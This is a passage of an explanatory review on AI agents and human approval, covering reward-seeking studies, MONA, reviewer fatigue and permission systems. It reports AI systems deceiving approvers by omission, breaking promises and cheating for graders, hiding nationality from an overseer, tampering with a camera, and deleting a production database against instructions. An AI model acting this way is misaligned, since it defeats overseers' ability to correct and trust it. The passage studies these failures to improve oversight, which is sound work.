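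Allowing false corrections can shorten the smallest explanation and never lengthens it, because it adds candidates to the search and removes none. In the rescue scenario, the plan is good and the false statement saves the teammate's time, so Chakraborti and Kambhampati discuss it as a white lie. They asked participants in a thought experiment how acceptable they found the lie.

If the planner had to correct all the approver's mistaken beliefs truthfully, a plan that was second-best in its own model would look second-best to her too. But if it can invent facts, it can make almost any workable plan look like the best one, for instance by telling her that every alternative is impossible, so its explanation no longer carries any information about the plan.

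Requiring each statement to be true does not stop a planner from misleading its approver. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planners that model the people around them, reserves the word "lies" for statements the system knows to be false, but notes that a minimal explanation can amount to a lie by omission, because it may rely on the person's mistaken beliefs to stay short. For example, the archive's owner doesn't know that her nightly backup has stopped, so a short explanation could rely on her belief that it still runs. A planner that had a model of her beliefs, and approval as a subgoal, would have a reason beyond brevity to leave the backup out, because mentioning it makes approval less likely. A designer therefore can't let the planner decide what to disclose based on what it estimates will satisfy her.

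### Do current models track who is judging them?

Agents built on language models have no table of actions to inspect, so researchers have to infer from behaviour whether a model takes its judges into account. That is difficult when the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work in training, rewards the same actions the developers want. A model that does what its developers want then acts identically to one that does what the grader rewards.

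Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which such beliefs change what the model does. Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt would have been a poor test, since models may recognise the set-up and respond to what they think the tester wants. Instead they wrote thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. In one version the grader prefers some feature $f$ and another authority, such as users or the company's leadership, prefers its opposite. In the other version the preferences are reversed. If $R$ is the share of runs in which the model shows the feature, the gap

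$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other doesn't}) - R(\text{other wants } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

is positive when the model sides with the grader. Setting the two authorities against each other matters, because in early tests a model told of only one authority's wish often inferred that the others shared it.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tests. They attributed this to that model's weak training.

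Researchers tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during capability training, before any safety training. As training went on, the grader's supposed preference increasingly influenced harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. This increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tests and uncertain in the other two. The model's choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

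The most striking result came from an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it could finish the task only by using that tool.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
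| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late snapshot's rate before it read any of the documents. The belief that honesty earned the reward therefore changed the model's behaviour, while the documents about a grader that wants tasks finished did not corrupt an honest model. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, also showed a small gap early and a large one late.

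Training that specifically rewards cheating on tests strengthened the tendency to favour the grader. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it raised the gap from 2 to 15 points.

Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable substitute for such experiments. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of awareness of a grader, although neither the model nor the prompt mentioned one. An approver who reads the agent's stated reasons along with its plan could still miss this kind of influence.

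The finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, posted on LessWrong by vigji on 4 December 2026, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, in which the effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it can't overturn the result for o3, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained on graded tasks acquires the tendency.

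A model that games its graders doesn't necessarily behave badly everywhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the most flawed graded tasks they could find. The model cheated readily on graded work, but it refused harmful requests that had nothing to do with grading, such as help with a terrorist plot, as reliably as the ordinary model did. It complied with them only when the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was plainly visible.

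The newest models also cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Models from several other developers cheated in at least 10% of runs. Gray Swan says even a low rate adds up, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day.

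All of this concerns automated graders, and the link to a person who approves plans is looser than it first appears. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, models favored the grader over other parties, including users. A model that seeks its grader's reward has a motive to win a user's approval only if approval was a sign of reward in its training. Companies do train models on users' reactions, and they could use decisions to accept or reject plans in the same way. These experiments did not test whether a model treats an approval prompt as a kind of grading.

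It is hard to predict how a model will change its behavior when it is being watched. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company had expected the opposite, and its experiments suggest that the models' guesses about what a test was measuring partly explain the difference.

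### Why varied training could favour it

There is a general reason to expect this tendency to grow. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

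Suppose a model goes through 1,000 training episodes spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind, such as always testing a particular sort of program, can earn a reward at most 100 times. Reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing it, can earn a reward in every episode. If the episodes cover 100 kinds of task instead, the habit can earn at most ten rewards, while reward-seeking can still earn all 1,000. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a toy model, finds that reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is diverse enough.

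Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, and it scores just as well as reward-seeking wherever the grader rewards what the user wants. The argument therefore predicts trouble mainly where graders make mistakes, because only reward-seeking gets the full score there. Adding more varied tasks with the same kind of grading mistake would make the problem worse. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motives that score well in training, and that it isn't certain any of them will arise. A test built around beliefs about graders could miss the other motives.

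### Approving the action instead of the outcome

Paul Christiano proposed a different basis for an agent's choices in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. A goal-directed agent chooses whatever it expects to lead to the best outcome. An approval-directed agent chooses the action that its operator would rate most highly. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* gives the definition as

$$\text{choose } a \text{ to maximise } V(a)$$

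where $V(a)$ is the extent to which the operator would consider $a$ a good action, upon reflection.

This need not encourage flattery, because the rating is hypothetical and applies to the action itself. For a planner with approval as a subgoal, the false report about the archive's copy is useful because it will cause the owner to click "approve". An approval-directed agent chooses actions by how she would rate them if she thought about them properly, and she would rate sending a false report badly. The agent gains nothing by changing her mind later, because its goal is not to bring about a later click.

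Christiano also expected such an agent to be easier to specify. Its overseer only has to recognise a sensible next step, rather than evaluate whole futures as she would if she were judging outcomes. She can also correct the agent as it works. This works only if she has access to what the agent knows, because a bad action can look sensible to someone who hasn't seen the error log.

Someone has to define "operator" and "upon reflection" precisely, which is difficult. In practice, an agent would use a learned prediction of the operator's rating, and that prediction would contain errors. An agent that searches thousands of actions for the one with the highest predicted rating will tend to choose one whose rating was overestimated. Limiting the search, or having the agent imitate actions that people have already endorsed, would reduce this effect but would make the agent somewhat less capable.

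### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a related idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for every reward that follows it. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_T$, training adjusts the action at step $t$ according to

$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

with later rewards often counting for somewhat less. MONA cuts the sum off after the current step and adds the overseer's approval $A_t$, her judgement of how useful the step is likely to be later on:

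$$r_t + A_t$$

The foresight then comes from the overseer. The agent can learn to take a step that pays off in a week only if the overseer can see beforehand that it is a good idea.

Suppose an agent writes the tests that a copy of the archive must pass, then makes the copy and earns a reward of 3 if the copy passes. The overseer rates strict tests at 0.9 and lax ones at 0.4. A copy passes strict tests 70% of the time and lax ones 95% of the time.

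| Tests the agent writes | Overseer's rating | Expected later reward | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Lax | 0.4 | 2.85 | 3.25 | 0.4 |

Ordinary training favours lax tests, even though it includes the overseer's rating, because lax tests make the later reward easier to get. MONA doesn't count that later reward when crediting the test-writing step, so training favours strict tests.

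Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led the model to write tests that its own code could easily pass, and MONA avoided this. In another, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them, with a reward for matching past decisions that had been biased by nationality. An overseer penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality in a way the overseer didn't detect, which did not happen with MONA. The third was a small grid world where an agent earned points for moving boxes, but people wanted it to move only one and used a camera to enforce the limit. The ordinarily trained agent learned to interfere with the camera, while the agent trained with MONA moved one box and stopped.

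In each case MONA worked without anyone detecting the undesired strategy, which is its main attraction for plans too long or too technical for a reviewer to check. The strategies needed an early step whose only benefit came later, and MONA does not reward that step for its later benefit.

MONA removes the credit for good long-term strategies along with bad ones. If compressing the archive now would make next month's move much quicker, an ordinary agent can discover this by trial and error, but MONA's agent will learn it only if the overseer already sees the benefit and rates compression highly. MONA's agents earned less of the reward that the environments measured. This was intended where that reward was flawed, but it is a real loss of ability where the reward is sound and the overseer is short-sighted. The method also needs an overseer, or a model of one, to rate every step in training.

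Cutting off later rewards removes one motive to manipulate an approver. A planner that moved the accounts department's files before asking for permission, so that a veto would be disruptive, would get no reward for the easier approval that followed. But a plan that someone reviews as a whole can be a single step. Its approval arrives within that step and still counts, so a plan that looks better than it is gets more reward than an honest one. If the overseer in the example mistakenly rated the lax tests at 0.95, MONA would train the agent to write lax tests, and nothing later in the process would correct the error.

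## When should an agent stop and ask?

During training, a model can rate every step an agent takes in place of a human overseer. Once the agent is deployed, a person answers its questions, and each answer leaves less attention for later questions that may matter more.

### A rule for asking

Suppose a step has probability $p$ of being bad, in which case it would lose $L$, and otherwise gains $G$. The approver stops a share $c$ of bad steps, her catch rate, and wrongly stops a share $f$ of good ones. A question about the step is worth asking if

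$$p\,c\,L > (1-p)\,f\,G + d + a$$

The left side is the loss the question is expected to prevent. The first term on the right is the gain lost when she stops a good step. The others are $d$, the loss from the delay, and $a$, the protection lost because she has less attention left for later questions. The off-switch game's condition for waiting has the same form, but it has no separate term for $a$ because it treats each question in isolation.

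In an illustrative example, an agent takes 100 steps, two of which would each cause a loss of 50. If it asks about all of them, the approver catches 5% of the harmful ones. If it asks about only ten, she catches 17% of the harmful ones among them. These rates are close to those in Anthropic's experiment, where testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% late in one. The last column assumes that the delay from each question causes a loss of 0.1.

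| Steps the agent asks about | Dangerous steps among them | Catch rate | Expected loss prevented | After subtracting the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 2 | 5% | 5 | −5 |
| Ten | 2 | 17% | 17 | 16 |
| Ten | 1 | 17% | 8.5 | 7.5 |

The 90 extra questions concern harmless steps, so they prevent no loss themselves, and they reduce the loss prevented from 17 to 5. That is a reduction of about 0.13 per question, which is more than the loss from the delay each question causes. A filter that picks the ten steps only has to find over 29% of the dangerous steps to prevent more loss than asking about everything.

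The example somewhat understates the value of asking about everything, because a dangerous step might come early, while the approver is still alert. It also assumes that she is more careful when asked fewer questions. If her catch rate were 17% either way, both approaches would prevent a loss of 17, and the filter would only save time. Even in the best row, 83 of the 100 is still lost, so a step that software can safely block by itself shouldn't depend on her answer.

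### A reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this trade-off with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many deliberately hard to classify. A language model scored each action's risk, and the agent asked about those that scored above a threshold. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, after which its reliability fell by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

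When the reviewer stayed reliable for 25 reviews, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about 64% of the actions let 42% through. If the threshold for asking was too high, the agent carried out dangerous actions without asking, and if it was too low, the reviewer was worn out by the time dangerous actions arrived. Turan says this result follows from the assumed decline in reliability. Nobody has yet measured how the reliability of people who review agents actually changes over many reviews. Also, two thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work.

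The best threshold for asking depends heavily on how often the reviewer catches bad actions. Turan's scoring gives a penalty of 1 for an unnecessary question and 50 for letting through one of the worst actions. With a perfect reviewer, an agent should ask about any action that has more than a 2% chance of being that bad, since $0.02 \times 50 = 1$. The chance has to be above 12% if the reviewer catches 17% of such actions, and above 40% if the reviewer catches 5%. An agent should therefore ask a poor reviewer less often, but it shouldn't carry out the remaining risky actions without asking if software could block them.

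An attacker can exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, an agent that asked for approval of 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. An agent that asked for approval of 26% kept the attack from succeeding until there were about 100 harmless actions, but by 250 it did no better than the first agent.

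To apply the rule, an organisation has to know what share of errors its reviewers catch. It can estimate this by planting errors, and planting them both early and late in a session would show how quickly attention declines. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer shows signs of fatigue. This could reveal an agent that is adapting to weaker review.

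### When feedback has a cost

In an assistance game, the machine shares the person's payoff, so it also has a reason to save her time. Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that the best policy is therefore sometimes to take an uncertain action without asking. Their example is a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would do almost nothing its owner disliked, but it would need so much attention that it would be nearly useless.

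Suppose rinsing a plate is worth 1 to a robot's owner, but there is a 1% chance that the robot breaks the plate, which is worth −5. An approver who stopped the robot only when the plate would break would save 0.05 on average. If the time and attention needed to answer the question are worth more than that, the robot should rinse the plate without asking.

Freedman and Gleave don't regard this as a serious failure, because the robot still asks when it is unsure about something important and still stops if told to. In a comment introducing the work, one of them writes that he would prefer such an assistant to one that always asks, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated, meaning that actions it considers 99% safe are safe 99% of the time. Calibration matters because a robot that is wrongly confident about its owner's preferences will skip the questions that could have corrected it.

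An agent can ask fewer questions by asking about whole plans instead of single actions, but people make more mistakes in judging a long conditional plan, and a planner that accounts for this has more reason to disregard their answers. One remedy is for the person to approve only plans that require the agent to ask again before every action. It is easy to check that a plan does this, and each later question is simple, but the number of questions grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

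### The Oversight Game

The person also has to decide whether a question deserves her attention. In Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game, a trained agent proposes an action at every step. A control layer around the agent either lets it act or asks the person, who at the same moment chooses either to trust the agent or to check the proposal. The proposed action goes ahead unless the layer asks and the person checks. If both happen, she can approve the action, substitute another or shut the agent down.

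The first theorem is about an agent that asks less. It assumes that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that one function $\Phi$ tracks both players' incentives. When either player alone changes policy, that player's expected payoff changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$. The person's payoff is then $\Phi$ plus a term $U$ that depends only on the agent's policy. The theorem also assumes that $U$ doesn't fall when the agent acts instead of asking, so the person gains nothing from the mere fact of being consulted. If the agent switches from asking to acting in some situation, her payoff changes by

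$$\Delta V_{\text{person}} = \Delta\Phi + \Delta U$$

If the switch benefits the agent, $\Delta\Phi$ is positive, and $\Delta U$ is never negative by assumption. The switch therefore can't harm her.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, in which case whatever benefits one obviously benefits the other. Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result for rewards that differ slightly. If each player's reward is within $\kappa$ of a shared one at every step, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the person's payoff by at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that limit is 40, so a small disagreement at each step could allow a large loss.

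The second theorem uses a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for asking and looking. It assumes that some pair of policies never leads to an unsafe action. Among such pairs, the one with the smallest total penalty for asking and looking is stable, because neither player can reduce that total alone without giving up safety. The designer must be able to list the unsafe actions in every situation. If the agent can't avoid a dangerous point, the person must also catch every unsafe action there, so an approver with a catch rate of 17% would not meet the assumption.

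A second stable outcome may exist that is much worse. Suppose the agent proposes an unsafe action with a penalty of 50, asking and looking cost 0.1 each, and the person always corrects the action if the agent asks and she looks. Both players then receive:

| | The person trusts | The person looks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| The agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome is for the agent to ask and the person to look, and neither would change course alone. But asking is wasted effort if the person never looks, as is looking if the agent never asks. So it is also stable for the agent to act without asking and the person to trust it without looking, which resembles what happens when a reviewer approves every request without reading it.

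In both of Overman and Bayati's experiments, the players learned the better outcome. In the first, an agent learned the shortest route to a goal on a small grid, and the researchers then placed lava across that route in three places. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way, so it replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. During training, the share of moves into lava fell from about 15% to zero. Both players intervened about half the time at first and in about 28% of steps by the end. Because they intervened so often early on, each often experienced what happened when the other cooperated. An agent whose approver already ignores its questions would not have that experience.

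The second experiment used 144 short scenarios in which an assistant handles email, payments or smart locks. In one, a user asks it to give guests access to a lock without making clear who they are or how long they may stay. Both players were copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters, trained separately on the same reward. At risky points, the agent's control layer asked 99.4% of the time and the model playing the human looked 99.8% of the time. At safe points, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

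This shows that two models can learn when to coordinate, at least in scenarios with two or three decisions each. It is weak evidence about people, because the simulated human never tired and looking at a question always led to a safe next step.

### Four ways to ask less

An approver who reviews a whole plan at once has only one question to answer, and she gets it before she is tired. But the question is hard, and she has to answer another whenever the agent needs a new plan. Whole-plan approval works best when the dangerous steps are visible from the start, as the deletion is in the archive plan.

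If the owner sets limits in advance, an agent can act freely within them and ask only before crossing one. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It reduces each request to four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the request does. If an agent asks to read a file in the archive folder, ConLeash can let the owner allow just that file or the whole folder. If she allows the folder, later reads there go ahead without a prompt, but a request to read her tax records prompts her again. She can also write prohibitions that no later permission overrides.

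On 984 recorded request sequences, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless requests through without a prompt and flagged or blocked 99.4% of those that exceeded their permissions. In 50 real sessions, it detected 278 of 291 boundary crossings. These figures measure only how well ConLeash chooses what to ask its users, who still have to answer. If it detects 95.5% of harmful requests and a user catches 17% of those she sees, together they stop only about 16%. In a study, 16 participants granted standing permissions with such limits 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in the ordinary design. This should reduce later prompts, but a boundary that is too wide permits everything inside it.

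In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose similar limits for whole groups of agents. A written specification sets out what the agents may do and where they must pause for a person. Separate software enforces it, so the system doesn't rely on the agents to limit themselves.

Another approach is to prompt only for irreversible steps. In terms of the rule, a reversible mistake has a small $L$, usually just the time it takes to reverse it. Li and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups with a single request. No prompt appeared, although the agent's instructions prohibited destructive operations. A prompt there would have been far more useful than dozens of prompts about edits to version-controlled files.

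This requires a way to recognise such steps. Yan built a program that used a language model to sort tools by their consequences, such as deleting something or spending money. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of consequence, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the ban should have covered. If the filter in the earlier example missed 14% of dangerous steps, it would prevent an expected loss of 14.6 instead of 17. Sending the program's uncertain cases to the user reduced its misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

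The agent can also pause at chosen points so that the user can check its work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents that asked for confirmation only at the end. Seven disliked this. When the result was wrong, they usually read the record from the beginning, found the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything after that point.

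Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a method for placing checkpoints. A program works backwards from the last step and, for each possible starting point, finds the next checkpoint that minimises the expected time to finish. That time includes the time to confirm the work and, for each place where the first error could occur, the chance of an error there multiplied by the time needed to find it and redo the work. Less reliable steps therefore get more frequent checks.

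A study with 48 people compared intermediate checks with a single check at the end, using simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with only a final check, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks. Almost all the benefit came from tasks with early errors, which were about 29% shorter with intermediate checks. Tasks with errors in the middle were about 2% shorter, and tasks with late errors were 4.5% longer.

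If an agent gets the second step of a ten-step task wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. A check after step 5 would reduce that to four. If the error is in the ninth step, the check after step 5 takes time without finding anything. The simulated agents got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, and six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes about 90% of ten-step tasks without an error, so most of its checks would be unnecessary.

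The method counts only time, so it might let an agent delete the originals without a check because the deletion takes a second and rarely fails. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions also count money and risk, and perhaps require confirmation for high-stakes actions no matter how reliable the agent seems.

### Rules that users write themselves

Users could also decide in advance which kinds of action an agent should ask about. Yan tested this in August 2026 in a preregistered experiment, with the hypotheses and main analyses fixed before the data came in. Of the 113 people in the main sample, 35 first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Another 34 answered all 18 of the simulated assistant's requests, and for the other 44 a model approved some of the requests.

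The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection, blocking 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with 60% for those who answered every approval request. The adjusted gap was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rule writers and the group with the model was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

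Some of the rule-writers joined later, when Yan no longer assigned people at random. The original randomised sample had 94 people, only 16 of whom wrote rules. In that sample, the gap between the rule-writers and those who answered every request was 25 points, so the later recruits don't explain the result.

Participants left most decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 when the assistant asked, and only 15 went ahead because of an "allow" rule.

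When the assistant did ask, the rule-writers approved 67% of the excessive actions, while people who saw every request approved 40%. Selection could explain part of this difference, since the strictest people may have chosen "never" and so received no prompt. But the rule-writers still blocked fewer excessive actions overall, even counting those blocked by "never" rules. If they had refused excessive requests as often as the other group, they would have blocked about 61% of the excessive actions, roughly the same share as that group.

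We can't tell from Yan's data why people who had written a rule were more lenient. Perhaps they felt protected by it and examined the request less carefully. The number of prompts can't be the reason, because they received fewer, 10.9 on average instead of 18. Here too, asking people less did not make them stricter, though they spent only about two minutes on their decisions.

Writing rules didn't reliably save time either. The group that wrote rules spent 129 seconds on its decisions, including the time to write the rules, compared with 142 for those who answered every request, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving might grow over a longer period, because users write the rules only once.

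"Ask" was often a reasonable choice, since one rule had to cover both useful and unwanted actions. A ban on spending would have stopped the airport ride the user needed, and the "never" rules did block 11 required actions. But 23 of the 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, which the task did not require. When the assistant then asked to read their private messages, 17 of the 23 agreed.

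Yan recommends that the screen for writing rules show which actions an "ask" rule would send back to the user. The software could also suggest narrower rules based on the user's answers, such as allowing messages to one recipient but asking about new ones. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a form of management by exception in which the agent acts after a short countdown unless the user cancels.
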